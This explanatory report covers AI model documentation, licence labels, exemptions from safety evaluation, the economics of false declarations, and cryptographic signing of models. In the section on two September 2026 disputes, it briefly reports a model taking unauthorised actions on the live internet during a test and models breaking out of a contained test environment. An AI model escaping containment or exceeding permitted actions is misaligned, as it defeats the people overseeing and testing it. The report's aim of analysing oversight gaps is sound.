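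Some omissions are deliberate, for understandable reasons. A detailed account of data sources and training methods would help competitors and could help people who want to sue. Wan and colleagues note that Anthropic settled one copyright case for $1.5 billion, and listing datasets makes it easier for rights holders to find their works in them. Even a developer that did nothing unlawful has this reason to withhold details, since a successful defence is expensive.

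IBM scored 95 points, so a large company can disclose far more than most do. But IBM sells mainly to other businesses, and such companies scored considerably higher on the index than those selling to consumers, perhaps because business customers ask for this information. Companies that signed the EU's Code of Practice also scored slightly higher, but mostly on matters such as usage policies rather than training data.

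### Inconsistent declarations

Even if every field were filled in, the entries could contradict one another. In *Don't Trust the Label*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2026) traced licence labels along 232,270 chains from dataset to model to application. They categorised the labels by the obligations each licence imposes and checked whether the category changed or disappeared along each chain.

In 62.3% of the chains, at least one part had no declared licence. Without a licence, the owner normally keeps all rights and nobody else has permission to reuse the work. Yet 88.8% of the chains that began with an unlicensed dataset led to a model with a definite licence label. A user who reads only the model's page sees that label and no sign that the dataset was unlicensed.

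The 62.3% is a share of chains, not models, and a few very popular datasets appear in many chains. A tenth of the unlicensed datasets accounted for 89.5% of the cases in which a model acquired a licence label its dataset lacked. One of them, the image collection ImageNet-1K, led to 243 models, 208 of which had a definite label. Clarifying the rights to a small number of datasets would therefore resolve much of the problem. The count may also be somewhat too high, because the researchers treated the label "other" as no licence, and some uploaders choose it for a licence they wrote themselves.

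Of the 87,639 chains where every part had a recognised label, 37.5% lost at least one category of obligation. Share-alike licences require anything built from a work to carry the same terms, but only 739 (4.7%) of the 15,678 chains that began with a share-alike dataset still had a share-alike label at the application. Every category that imposes such obligations survived in fewer than 7% of chains, while the permissive category survived in 95.1%. Most developers choose a permissive licence for their own work anyway, so their label will usually match a permissive dataset's even if they never looked at it. The higher survival rate therefore does not show that people who use permissive datasets are more careful.

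The losses can hide restrictions that matter to a buyer. Some licences written for AI models forbid uses such as surveillance or medical decision-making. StarCoder, a model that writes code, has a licence of this kind, but 314 of the 321 licensed applications built on it do not. If the hospital group's supplier had started from a model with such a licence and labelled its own version Apache-2.0, the group could break the original terms without seeing them.

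A changed label does not prove that a licence was broken. Courts have not settled whether a model's weights count as a work derived from the training data. If the weights do not count, a share-alike dataset may place no duty on the model's maker. The study compares labels and does not determine legal status, a limitation acknowledged in the paper. It also covers only models whose makers named their datasets, and these makers may be more or less careful than others.

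Documents can also disagree because they describe different versions. Xu and colleagues found that the card for StarCoder2-15B points to a paper that gives emissions figures only for the two smaller StarCoder2 models. The repositories linked from the cards of two older Qwen models now describe Qwen3. A Code Llama card gives training emissions of 65.3 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, while the paper gives 228.55. The card covers nine models and the paper, updated later, covers twelve, so both figures may be right, but a buyer who missed the notes would suspect an error.

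These mismatches barely changed the averages in the code-model study. Leaving out the StarCoder2 evidence, for example, lowered the average for the developers' own documents from 2.71 to 2.70. They matter more to someone checking a single model, who may take a figure from the wrong document.

### False declarations

Showing that a declaration is false requires evidence from outside the documents, such as a statement from the data's owner. For example, Books3, a dataset of 196,640 books taken from a pirate library, circulated under an MIT licence label, although Jewitt and colleagues report that the rights holders had never given permission. Models trained on it were then released under their own licences, which hid the problem further. The Danish Rights Alliance, which represents rights holders, forced the dataset's withdrawal in 2023.

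A model's weights can contradict a declaration about its base model. Fine-tuning changes the weights only slightly, so the result usually still resembles its parent. Bin Adil and Aamir (2026), in *modelDNA*, describe three disputes in which outsiders used this resemblance or other comparisons as evidence. In one, in June 2024, outsiders showed that the Llama3-V project had largely copied another model, MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5. In another, in September 2024, comparisons of the weights undermined the claims made for Reflection-70B, which its makers had promoted as a breakthrough in fine-tuning.

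The third dispute remains unresolved. In July 2025, an anonymous group compared Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE with Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B by measuring how widely the weights vary in corresponding parts of every layer. Plotted from the first layer to the last, the two models' curves had a correlation of 0.927, where 1 would be a perfect match and unrelated models typically score between 0.3 and 0.7. Huawei denied deriving its model from Alibaba's. The analysis later went offline, and no neutral party could rerun it.

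Bin Adil and Aamir built a tool to make such comparisons routine. In a small test, it identified the correct parent for all 13 models whose parent was among the candidates, and it produced no false matches in 107 comparisons with the wrong parent. They had to choose models whose publishers had documented their origin elsewhere, because the tool was meant to check the base-model field itself. Their cases show that false or disputed declarations occur, but not how often. *TensorDex* notes that users also copy metadata from other repositories. This can put a wrong parent in the field without any intent to deceive.

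Software that fills in missing documentation may add errors. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) tested a system that uses a language model to write cards from a repository's files and linked papers. Of the cards, 54.17% were entirely correct. The flawed ones typically had an error in only one section, and 60% of the errors were statements that did not match the source the card cited. A reader could find these by checking the source, but a company that generated cards to fill empty fields would replace some missing declarations with false ones.

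Jewitt and colleagues recommend that buyers follow a model's declared datasets back to their own pages, compare the licences, and treat a conflict or a gap as a risk. The hospital group could do this for the dataset its supplier names in declaration (c). This would reveal a share-alike dataset behind an Apache-2.0 model, or a dataset with no licence. It would not have revealed the problem with Books3, because the dataset itself carried the MIT label, so the group would also have had to ask where the books came from.

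## How can a declaration lead to a skipped safety evaluation?

A wrong licence label or an empty dataset field does limited harm as long as readers treat the documentation as a starting point for their own questions. The harm grows when a rule acts on a declaration that nobody has checked. Many release rules take this form:

if the maker declares property P, it may skip evaluation E.

The hospital group could easily adopt such a rule. Suppose it buys the model, has its clinicians judge several hundred draft replies, and then agrees that the supplier may install any update the supplier declares "not material" without a new trial. Here P is "nothing material has changed" and E is the clinicians' trial. The supplier's declaration now determines whether the clinicians test an update. Such a rule is an exemption, and AI law contains several.

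An exemption from a safety evaluation can fail because the declaration is false. Even a true declaration can lead to a failure if the declared property is a poor guide to the risk the evaluation would have measured. Both failures are hard to notice afterwards, because the skipped evaluation was the one most likely to reveal them. For example, if a company declares that its new model is no better at hacking than the last one, and this cancels the outside test of hacking ability, the people who could have contradicted the company never run the model.

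### Why rules contain exemptions

Safety evaluations need skilled people and time, and both are scarce. The European Commission's Code of Practice treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations of a major risk, and it names four risks that every company must assess. A team that evaluated all four in turn would need 80 business days per model. The experts who led the drafting assumed that the safety chapter would apply to about 5 to 15 companies, but *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the EU's compute threshold by the end of 2028. Evaluating 200 models once would take 16,000 team-days, or about 73 years for one team working 220 days a year. Evaluators can share tools between models and work in parallel, so the real burden would be lower, but evaluating weak models would still leave them less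 time for strong ones.

If a company has fully assessed a model and then releases a smaller, weaker version with the same safeguards, a second full assessment will probably reach the same conclusion. The Code therefore lets companies reuse earlier assessments that are still appropriate. Similarly, it doesn't require a company to protect a model's weights against theft if the model is less capable than one that anyone can download, because a thief would gain little.

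This argument depends on the model being no more dangerous than the one already assessed, and small updates can change a model more than their names suggest. About a month after the launch of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, tested a newer version on two simulated computer networks that a model has to break into. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reports that the newer version completed one of them in 6 of 10 attempts and the other, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10. A rule that exempted new versions of an assessed model from evaluation would have left these capabilities untested.

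### Compute thresholds

The most widely used exemption depends on how much computation was used to train the model. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. California's SB 53 and the state laws modelled on it set the threshold at 10²⁶. Models below the threshold are normally exempt from the extra duties.

The developer calculates its model's total training compute. The AI Act gives it two weeks to notify the Commission after the model reaches the threshold, or after the developer learns that it will. The Commission can also classify a model on its own initiative, but it needs a reason to investigate. A developer whose total is below the threshold files nothing, so the absence of a notification may serve as the declaration that removes the duties.

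The total computing power used for training depends on what the developer counts. Training usually begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict a very large body of text. Developers then fine-tune the model and use reinforcement learning, which rewards it for good answers. They may also use another model to write synthetic training text. The AI Act's recitals, which explain how to read the law, include pretraining, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data. SB 53 includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, but does not mention synthetic data.

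Suppose a developer used 7 × 10²⁴ operations for pretraining, 2 × 10²⁴ for reinforcement learning and 2 × 10²⁴ to generate synthetic text. The total is 1.1 × 10²⁵, just over the EU threshold. An engineer who had not read the recitals might leave out the synthetic text and get 9 × 10²⁴, and the developer would then conclude that the systemic-risk rules did not apply. An outsider could find this honest mistake only with records of the computing work.

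Even a correct compute total may be a poor guide to risk. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that most Claude models released that year had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Some of these models set new performance records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), and Kaplan attributes this to rapid improvements in training methods. A developer could therefore truthfully declare that a model is below the state threshold even though it is among the most capable in the world.

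backslashN (2026) reports in *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other work after pretraining. In a reply, Vladimir Nesov points out that the word "most" in the statement leaves room for Anthropic's largest models to have used more. A company with one model above 10²⁶ is still subject to SB 53 and must publish a safety framework. But SB 53 requires a transparency report at release only for models above that threshold, so the company could release a strong model below it without one. Anthropic publishes system cards for its leading models anyway, but a less forthcoming company could publish nothing about such a model.

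Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that a training-compute threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs alone may miss some capable models and had already left an incident involving Hugging Face outside regulation, according to IT之家's Chinese news report *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ since June 2026, though it expects the change to cover more of its own models. McCandlish also said that outsiders had generally overestimated how much compute Claude models needed. Outside estimates are therefore a weak check on declarations, since a regulator who had relied on them might have accused Anthropic of under-reporting when its figures were right.

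Lowering the threshold would cover more of these models, but it would also cover many ordinary ones. The research group Epoch AI warns that any fixed compute threshold will cover a growing number of models unless regulators raise it. A higher threshold, however, would miss more of the capable models that improved training methods let developers build with less compute. The people who drafted the Code's safety chapter asked the Commission to update the threshold, to consider measures of capability, and to give companies a quick way to contest the presumption of systemic risk.

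Other single measures have similar weaknesses. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Kaplan objects that reinforcement learning can make a model more capable without changing its pretraining loss. Radar Digital reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's combined index of capability tests. An exemption for models that stayed above a certain loss would have treated the three as equivalent.

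*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) makes the best case for keeping a compute threshold. It argues that compute should serve as a first filter that triggers notification and closer examination, the results of which can guide decisions about safeguards. It also argues that regulators should update the threshold and combine it with other measures. The main advantage of compute is that a developer can estimate it before training, but can measure capability only once the model exists.

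In June 2026, Anthropic proposed a framework that would add a financial test to the model-size test. Federal rules would cover only developers of very large models whose annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose annual AI research budget exceeds $1 billion, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Revenue is harder to misstate than compute because accountants already audit it. But the proposal would still exempt a rich company whose models fell below the size limit.

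### The EU Code's "similarly safe or safer" models

The EU Code contains a more complex exemption for companies whose models are already above the compute threshold. A company can treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one, called the safe reference model, and then skip some of the work. The company makes this comparison separately for each risk, so a model might qualify as similarly safe on chemical weapons but not on cyberattacks.

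The earlier model qualifies as a reference for a given risk if it meets all of these conditions:

1. It went on the market before the Code's safety chapter came out in July 2025, or it has completed the full risk assessment, with an acceptable result, and the AI Office has its Model Report.
2. The company knows enough about its design, abilities, tendencies and safeguards. The Code assumes this for the company's own models. For another developer's model, the company can rely on the same assumption only if it has everything it would need to do the full assessment itself, including the weights.
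3. The company has no other reasonable grounds to believe that the risk is unacceptable.

The company then compares the new model with the reference:

1. After identifying the risks, the company does not reasonably foresee any materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
2. The new model scores no higher than the reference, within a negligible margin of error, on light-weight benchmarks of general ability and of abilities relevant to the risk. The company may disregard minor increases that do not materially raise the risk.
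3. The company knows of no difference in abilities, tendencies or safeguards that could foreseeably raise the risk materially, and has no other reasonable grounds to think that the risk has risen.

The company must also leave a safety margin for measurement errors and for anything it does not know about the reference. If the reference later loses its status, the company has six months to find another suitable reference or to complete everything it skipped.

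| Duty | Ordinary model | "Similarly safe or safer" model |
|---|---|---|
| Independent evaluators test the model before release | Required, unless the company searched early and found nobody qualified | Not required |
| Independent evaluators get free access after release | Required | Not required |
| An updated Model Report every six months | Required for the company's most capable models, with some exceptions | Not required if the model has the status for every identified risk |
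| A public summary of the Model Report | Required if necessary to assess or reduce the risk | Not required |
| The company's own evaluations | Required | Still required, though it can reuse earlier work that remains appropriate |
| A Model Report for the AI Office | Required | Still required, and it must justify the status |

The exemption mostly removes outside scrutiny. The company still has to test the new model and report to the AI Office, but independent evaluators may never see the model, and the public may get no summary.

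Most of the conditions depend on what the company foresees and knows. This is reasonable because nobody knows the model better, but a company that has not looked for a difference can truthfully report that it knows of none. An outsider could most easily repeat the benchmark comparison, but "light-weight" benchmarks may not measure enough. AISI's *More compute, more capability* shows that limiting how much computing an AI agent (a model that carries out a task in many steps) may use during a test can change its measured ability. AISI's cyber tests capped models at 2.5 million tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes, though its experiments had used up to 100 million. Shah reports that recent models would probably gain the most from a larger allowance. A new model that gets the same score as its reference on a short test may therefore be much stronger when it has more time.

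The Code partly protects against this by requiring the benchmarks to meet the standards for its other evaluations, which require a company to draw out the model's full abilities. However, a company that gave both models all the computing power they could use would no longer be running a light test. Companies and the AI Office will have to reconcile these requirements.

Chance also affects the comparison. Suppose that a model answers 80% of a 200-question benchmark correctly. The standard error, the typical size of the chance error in such a score, is

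√(0.8 × 0.2 / 200) ≈ 0.028, or 2.8 percentage points.

The typical error in the difference between two such models' scores is about 4 points, treating their results as independent, so a company could not tell from this benchmark whether the new model was one point better. Reducing that error to half a point would take about 12,800 questions. The Code's safety margin should prevent a company from using this uncertainty in its own favour, for instance by requiring the new model to score clearly below the reference, but the Code does not set the size of the margin.

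The company also decides whether the model has the status. The AI Office can disagree once it reads the justification, but the company may submit that part of the Model Report late, when customers are already using the model. If a reference later loses its status, the six-month period means a model could stay on sale for about that long before the company completes the missing evaluation.

### How small steps add up

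Imagine a rule that lets a company skip an evaluation if the new model scores at most one point higher than the previous release. The company makes a fully assessed model that scores 50, and then ten more releases, each one point better than the last. Every declaration is true and every release is exempt, but the tenth scores 60. If s₀ is the score of the assessed model and d the allowed increase, the score after n releases can reach

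s₀ + n × d = 50 + 10 × 1 = 60.

If the company must always compare with the fully assessed model, the limit is

s₀ + d = 50 + 1 = 51,

however many releases there are. The company would need a new full assessment for any model scoring above 51. Once it passed, that model could become the new reference.

The capability scores of the three Claude Sonnet models rose by 3 points and then by 7. A rule that waived safety evaluation for gains of up to 7 points over the previous release would have exempted both successors, although the last scored 10 points above the first. If the rule had measured gains from the first model instead, it would have required an evaluation of Claude 3.7, the last of the three.

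Whether the Code permits such chains depends on how one reads it. The benchmark condition compares the new model with a safe reference model, which must have "completed the full systemic risk assessment and mitigation process". A company could argue that an exempted model also completed this process, because the process allows similarly safe models to go without independent evaluators. The exempted model could then serve as the reference for the next release, and so on.

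The Code's repair rule suggests that a model exempted as similarly safe cannot serve as a reference for another model. Under this rule, if a reference loses its status, the company may have to complete "all previously exempted and/or reduced parts" of the full process. This wording implies that an exempted model has not completed all the parts, as a reference must. Under the Code's recitals, companies should also interpret its terms in light of its purpose, which is to assess and reduce systemic risk. This stricter reading is more plausible, but the Code would be clearer if it stated the restriction explicitly.

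Even under the stricter reading, outsiders may not have tested the reference model. A company that searches early for qualified evaluators and finds none can complete the full process without them, provided it accounts for the added uncertainty. Models on the market before July 2025 can be references without going through the process at all. The Code's drafters named OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as the most advanced models of that time, and each could serve as its developer's reference if no reasonable grounds for concern have emerged. This exemption has a limited effect on frontier models, because the newest ones score well above those of mid-2025 and so fail the benchmark comparison. It matters more for smaller and cheaper models, which also reach many users.

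US medical device regulation allows chains of equivalence claims. Under the 510(k) route, a manufacturer can get a device cleared by showing that it is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market. The earlier device may itself have reached the market through equivalence, and the chain can go back to devices sold before May 28, 1976, when the modern law took effect. The manufacturer must show that the intended use is the same and that any difference in technology does not raise different questions of safety or effectiveness. In 2005 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared a metal-on-metal hip implant from DePuy, part of Johnson & Johnson, by this route without a clinical trial of the device. DePuy recalled it in 2010 after many patients needed repeat surgery.

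The FDA examines a declaration of equivalence before the device goes on sale. The EU Code lets the company decide, and the AI Office reads its reasons, possibly after the release. On the strict reading, however, the Code requires a reference model that was fully assessed or that predates the Code, and the FDA's 510(k) route has no such requirement for its reference devices.

The hospital group can apply the fixed-reference rule to its own updates. Suppose it accepts any update that lowers the refusal rate on the safety test by no more than one percentage point. If it compares each version with the one before, a rate of 97% could fall to 87% after ten updates. If it compares every update with the version its clinicians tried, the rate cannot fall below 96% without a new trial. The group only has to keep the results for the version its clinicians tried and run the test itself.

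### When a false declaration pays

A company that wants to skip an evaluation may be tempted to declare something it knows is false. In the simplest economic model, this pays when

S > p × F,

where S is what the company saves by skipping the evaluation, p is the probability that someone detects the false declaration, and F is the penalty.

New York's RAISE Act sets a maximum fine of $1 million for a first violation. At that maximum, the expected penalty is $100,000 if the chance of detection is 10% and $500,000 if it is 50%. The fine alone would not deter a company that saves more than $1 million by skipping the evaluation, even if detection were certain.

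The saving could easily be larger. The law applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, or about $1.37 million a day. Suppose that a new model raises the revenue of a company of that size by 10%, and that skipping an evaluation brings the release forward by 20 business days, or 28 calendar days. The company gains

$1.37 million × 10% × 28 ≈ $3.8 million,

before counting the evaluators' fees. The true delay may be shorter, since companies can run evaluations alongside other work. But even a week's delay would cost about $960,000, and a company with ten times the revenue would lose ten times as much.

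If L stands for losses beyond the fine, such as lost contracts, lawsuits and damage to the company's reputation, the condition becomes S > p × (F + L). For a company that sells to hospitals and governments, L may be far larger than F. Employees may also refuse to take part, or report the company. The original condition, S > p × F, shows how weak the fine is by itself, but does not predict that companies will lie.

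A larger penalty helps if it grows with the company's size. The EU AI Act allows regulators to fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If the maximum fine is €15 million, a detection probability just above 25% would make a false declaration that saves €3.8 million unprofitable.

Raising the probability of detection, p, also helps. Exemptions tend to lower it by removing the outside evaluation, but legislators can add another source of detection. Illinois did this by requiring audits, which will check whether companies comply with their own safety policies. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the Illinois law, according to Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring*. If an auditor examined a random one in five exempted releases and always recognised a false declaration, p would be 20% for each release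 even with no other source of detection.

### Two disputes of September 2026

Two public disputes were about evaluations that outsiders expected of AI companies. Neither reporters nor officials have established that a company made a false declaration in either case.

In the first case, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on September 1 without giving AISI access for testing beforehand. AISI had tested earlier Anthropic models before release, and this was the first time the company had left it out, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Similar US organisations did get access. Mythos 5.1 is the version of Claude Fable 5.1 with relaxed safeguards for cybersecurity and life sciences work, and only vetted organisations can use it.

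Anthropic said that Mythos 5.1 was available only to some US organisations and that it was working with the US government to expand access to partners at home and abroad as quickly as possible (Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*). It has not explained why it left out the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, summarising the Financial Times, reports that Anthropic declined to comment and that some British officials suspected the US government had requested the exclusion, though nobody has confirmed this. In June, the US had temporarily barred foreign users from Anthropic's most advanced models. The British Cabinet Office responded that AISI continued to work closely with Anthropic and had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

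AISI's tests depend on companies' cooperation, so Anthropic did not need an exemption to skip them. None of these reports describes a declaration that Mythos 5.1 was as safe as its predecessor or that testing was unnecessary. The case instead shows how easily a company can skip a voluntary evaluation, even one that had been producing useful evidence. In August, AISI reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during a cybersecurity test. Anthropic replied that the model's safeguards had been deliberately removed and that it had been given internet access for the test, according to Dünya's *Anthropic İngiltere’ye kapıyı kapattı*. Testing Mythos 5.1 under the same conditions could have shown whether the behaviour had changed.

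The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, brought the other complaint. It alleges that OpenAI broke SB 53 at least three times in 2026, most recently with the release of GPT-6 Astra. SB 53 lets a company write its own safety framework but requires the company to follow it. In May, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework that said it would assess every new model for four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, chemical, biological or similar weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of control over AI. For each kind, it would assign the model a risk tier from one to three, which would determine the safeguards.

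*OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI's system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra do not contain these tiers. The cards report assessments under a different document, the company's Preparedness Framework, under which Astra's cyber abilities were classified as "critical", the highest level. The Midas Project says this framework does not include an assessment of loss of control. The omission drew attention because OpenAI had disclosed in July that its models had broken out of a contained test environment and reached the internet.

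OpenAI told Fortune that it was "confident" in its compliance. It said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach to serious risks and the Frontier Governance Framework described how its practices fit particular legal requirements.

OpenAI declared that it would assess each model in the four categories and assign tiers. It did not publish the tiers in the system cards, though its staff may have assigned them internally. Part of the legal question is whether the framework required a separate assessment for each model or allowed work under the Preparedness Framework to count. Even if that work counted, OpenAI would still need to explain the missing assessment of loss of control. The fine is up to $1 million per violation, so the maximum would be $3 million if California counted each of the three releases as one violation.

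Here, too, OpenAI did not invoke a formal exemption. But a buyer who read the May framework and assumed that every later model had a loss-of-control tier would have relied on an evaluation for which there is no evidence in the system cards. A regulator would have to ask OpenAI for each release's dated assessment records to find out whether the evaluation took place.

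## How is a declaration tied to one exact model or dataset?

A dated assessment record helps a regulator only if it covers the model that went on sale. Similarly, the hospital group needs to check its supplier's declaration that the weights on offer are the ones it tested. One hash is enough to check a single file, but a model usually comes as a folder. The folder contains the weights, which are often split across many files, as well as configuration files and a tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. Replacing the tokenizer can change the model's answers even if the weights stay the same.

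### From a folder to one signature

CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), guidance from an industry coalition on AI security, recommends one signed list for the whole folder. The supplier takes the first four steps and the hospital group the last two:

1. Compute a hash of every file.
2. Write the file names and hashes into a manifest, in a fixed format, so that the same folder always gives the same manifest.
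3. Sign the manifest and store the signature in a separate file, which leaves the model's own files unchanged.
4. Record the signature in a public log.
5. Check the signature, and check that the signer is the company the group expected.
6. Recompute the hashes of the downloaded files and compare each one with the manifest.

The group accepts the model only if every file matches. If the folder offers the weights in several formats, the group can limit its check to the files it will use.

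The supplier can also hash the manifest itself:

m = SHA256(manifest).

Changing any file changes m, so this short value identifies the whole folder. A tester can sign the statement "model m refused 97% of the requests", and anyone who holds the folder can check whether the statement is about their copy.

CoSAI advises makers to sign a model as early as possible, because an insider could alter it between the end of training and its publication. Users should verify the model after downloading it and again just before loading it. Fisa acknowledges that, in Caleta, another program could replace the file after the check and before the model starts.

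Datasets work the same way, but may contain millions of documents. A Merkle tree keeps the checks small. The publisher hashes every document, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, and repeats this until one hash, the root, remains:

parent = SHA256(left hash, right hash).

To prove that one document is in a dataset of n documents, the publisher supplies the neighbouring hash at each level of the hash tree, about log₂ n hashes in total. For 15 million documents that is 24 hashes, or 768 bytes, and the rest of the dataset stays private. A rights holder could use this proof to confirm that a particular book was included. Proving that a book was left out is much harder, because the checker would need the full list of hashes, and even then a copy of the book with one extra space would have a different hash.

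### Keys, identities and the public log

If a company signs everything with one long-lived private key, anyone who steals that key can produce signatures that look exactly like the company's. Sigstore, an open-source signing project, avoids long-lived keys. Its *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes how the signer first proves its identity through a login service. Sigstore then issues a certificate that ties a key to that identity and lasts just long enough to sign one model. The signature and certificate go into a transparency log, a public record that accepts new entries but where nobody can change old ones unnoticed. The signer publishes the model with a proof that its entry is in the log, so users can still check the signature after the certificate expires.

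If an insider or someone with a stolen login signs a bad model, the log will contain a public entry that the company did not expect. The log does not prevent the signing, so it helps only if the company watches it and reacts before customers install the model.

| What happens | Result of the hospital group's check |
|---|---|
| Someone swaps one weights file | Fails: the file's hash differs from the manifest |
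| Someone swaps the file and edits the manifest to match | Fails: the signature no longer fits the manifest |
| Someone swaps the file, writes a new manifest and signs it with their own key | Passes only if the group accepts the attacker's identity |
| Someone steals the supplier's key or login and signs a bad model | Passes, though the supplier may spot the entry in the log |
| The supplier signs files that an insider has already altered | Passes |

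The third row shows the same problem as a hash printed beside the file it describes. The user must tell the signing software which signer's identity to expect, and a user who copies that identity from a tampered download page will approve the attacker's signature. The hospital group should take the identity from the contract instead.

NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that since March 2025 the company has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue. NVIDIA tells customers to download the model, the signature and the certificate needed to check them from the same catalogue service. An attacker who controlled that service could replace all three. A customer who checked the model with a certificate saved earlier or obtained another way would notice the replacement.

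One of NVIDIA's examples is a copy of Meta's Llama 3.1. NVIDIA's signature shows that NVIDIA published those files. Someone who wants to know whether the files match Meta's own release needs a hash from Meta.

### Which format does what

The signed manifest covers declaration (a), provided the testers recorded m. Declarations (b) and (c), about the base model and the fine-tuning data, need records of how the files came to exist. Engineers have adapted several formats from ordinary software for this purpose. They overlap less than their number suggests:

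| Format | What it contributes |
|---|---|
| in-toto | A common structure for statements: it identifies files by hash, then states something about them |
| OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) | One signed manifest for all the files of a model |
| Sigstore | Short-lived certificates and the public log |
| SLSA | A record of how someone built a file, and levels for how well the build was protected |
| CycloneDX and SPDX | Bills of materials, which list components, licences and known flaws |

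OMS is the newest of these. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) explains that OMS works with any model format and can include datasets in the manifest. It accepts Sigstore's short-lived certificates, a company's existing certificates or a bare key. A bare key is the easiest to adopt, but the buyer then has to find out whose key it is.

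An OMS manifest is an in-toto statement. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes how a signing envelope joins the manifest to its signature and a Sigstore bundle wraps the envelope. SLSA records and bills of materials can be in-toto statements too, as a developer with the username ralphbean points out on the model-signing project's issue tracker. He also asks whether the model's signature should include the hashes of these other statements. Without the hashes, someone could remove an unfavourable statement from the download unnoticed, but including them would mean signing the model again to add a test result later.

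SLSA's levels describe the build process. At Build Level 1, the producer supplies a record of how it built the file. At Level 2, a hosted build service generates and signs the record. At Level 3, the service also isolates builds from one another and keeps the signing key away from the people whose code it runs. The SolarWinds attack, discovered in 2020, shows why the build process matters. Intruders inserted malicious code while the company was building its software, and SolarWinds then put its genuine signature on the result. For a model, a Level 3 record would be good evidence of which training program ran on which inputs, but the level doesn't cover the quality of the training data.

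### Joining the records across a model's life

The supplier's model depends on a base model, a dataset and a training program, each with its own history. *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) presents a prototype that links these histories. Software running beside the training program hashes the inputs and outputs of each step. The step runs in a trusted execution environment, which isolates it from the machine's owner and signs a record of what happened. Each record includes the hashes of the records for its inputs, so changing an early record breaks its link to the later ones. The records go into an adapted version of Sigstore's log.

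With Atlas, the company that secretly continued training on dataset B could not hide this by publishing only its first logs, because either no record would list the released weights as an output, or the record that did would contain dataset B's hash.

The Atlas prototype added less than 8% to training time in two small fine-tuning jobs, one on BERT, a small language model from 2018, and the other on a model that ranks search results. Saving earlier results and running checks in parallel cut verification time by up to half compared with the unoptimised version. The researchers call these tests preliminary. The 8% figure is a poor guide to how much recording would slow a frontier training run, because the jobs were small and the protected environment covered the main processor, whereas large models train mostly on graphics chips. Atlas assumes that the hardware has no known flaws and that whoever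 runs the log is honest.

TAIBOM, the signed bill of materials from Safronov and colleagues, has separate signed records for the datasets, training code, weights, configuration and the code that runs the finished model, with links between them. An operator can therefore trace a flawed training library to every model trained with it, even if the finished product doesn't contain the library. Safronov and colleagues say that CycloneDX and SPDX can list a dataset and its hash but do not connect it cryptographically to the weights trained on it. They compared the formats feature by feature and did not measure how much time or storage TAIBOM needs. They also leave open how to withdraw a signed record after a component turns out to be compromised.

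Very large datasets are another open problem, for which they suggest signing the hashes of only a sample of the data. This would be risky if an attacker could see which parts the signature covered, since changing the others would go unnoticed. A safer version is to hash everything once and let the checker recompute a random share f of the blocks. If an attacker has changed k blocks, the chance of catching at least one is about

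1 − (1 − f)ᵏ.

If a verifier checks a random 1% of the blocks (f = 1%) and 250 blocks have been changed, the chance of catching at least one changed block is about 92%. If the attacker fits all the changes into one block, the chance is 1%.

*Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) proposes extending the chain to each answer. A provider would sign every response with a key tied to a particular deployment. That deployment's record would point back to the weights and then to the training data. The proposal is one person's Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many internet standards. It is not itself a standard, and its expiry date was October 2, 2026.

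### What the signature leaves out

Sharif's sample record for a training dataset has a field stating whether all the data is licensed. A company can enter "true", sign the record and link it correctly to the weights, and the chain will pass every check even if the data was pirated. CoSAI recommends that buyers decide which signers to believe and trust a signer less after a false claim, but this works only if somebody discovers that the claim was false.

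A true declaration may also stop applying when the product changes:

| Change after the safety test | Would comparing hashes reveal it? |
|---|---|
| Further fine-tuning | Yes |
| Quantization (storing the weights at lower precision) | Yes, because it produces new files |
| A different tokenizer or configuration file | Yes, if the manifest lists the file |
| A new system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model | No, unless the prompt is in a listed file |
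| A new filter on questions or answers | No, unless the manifest covers the filter |

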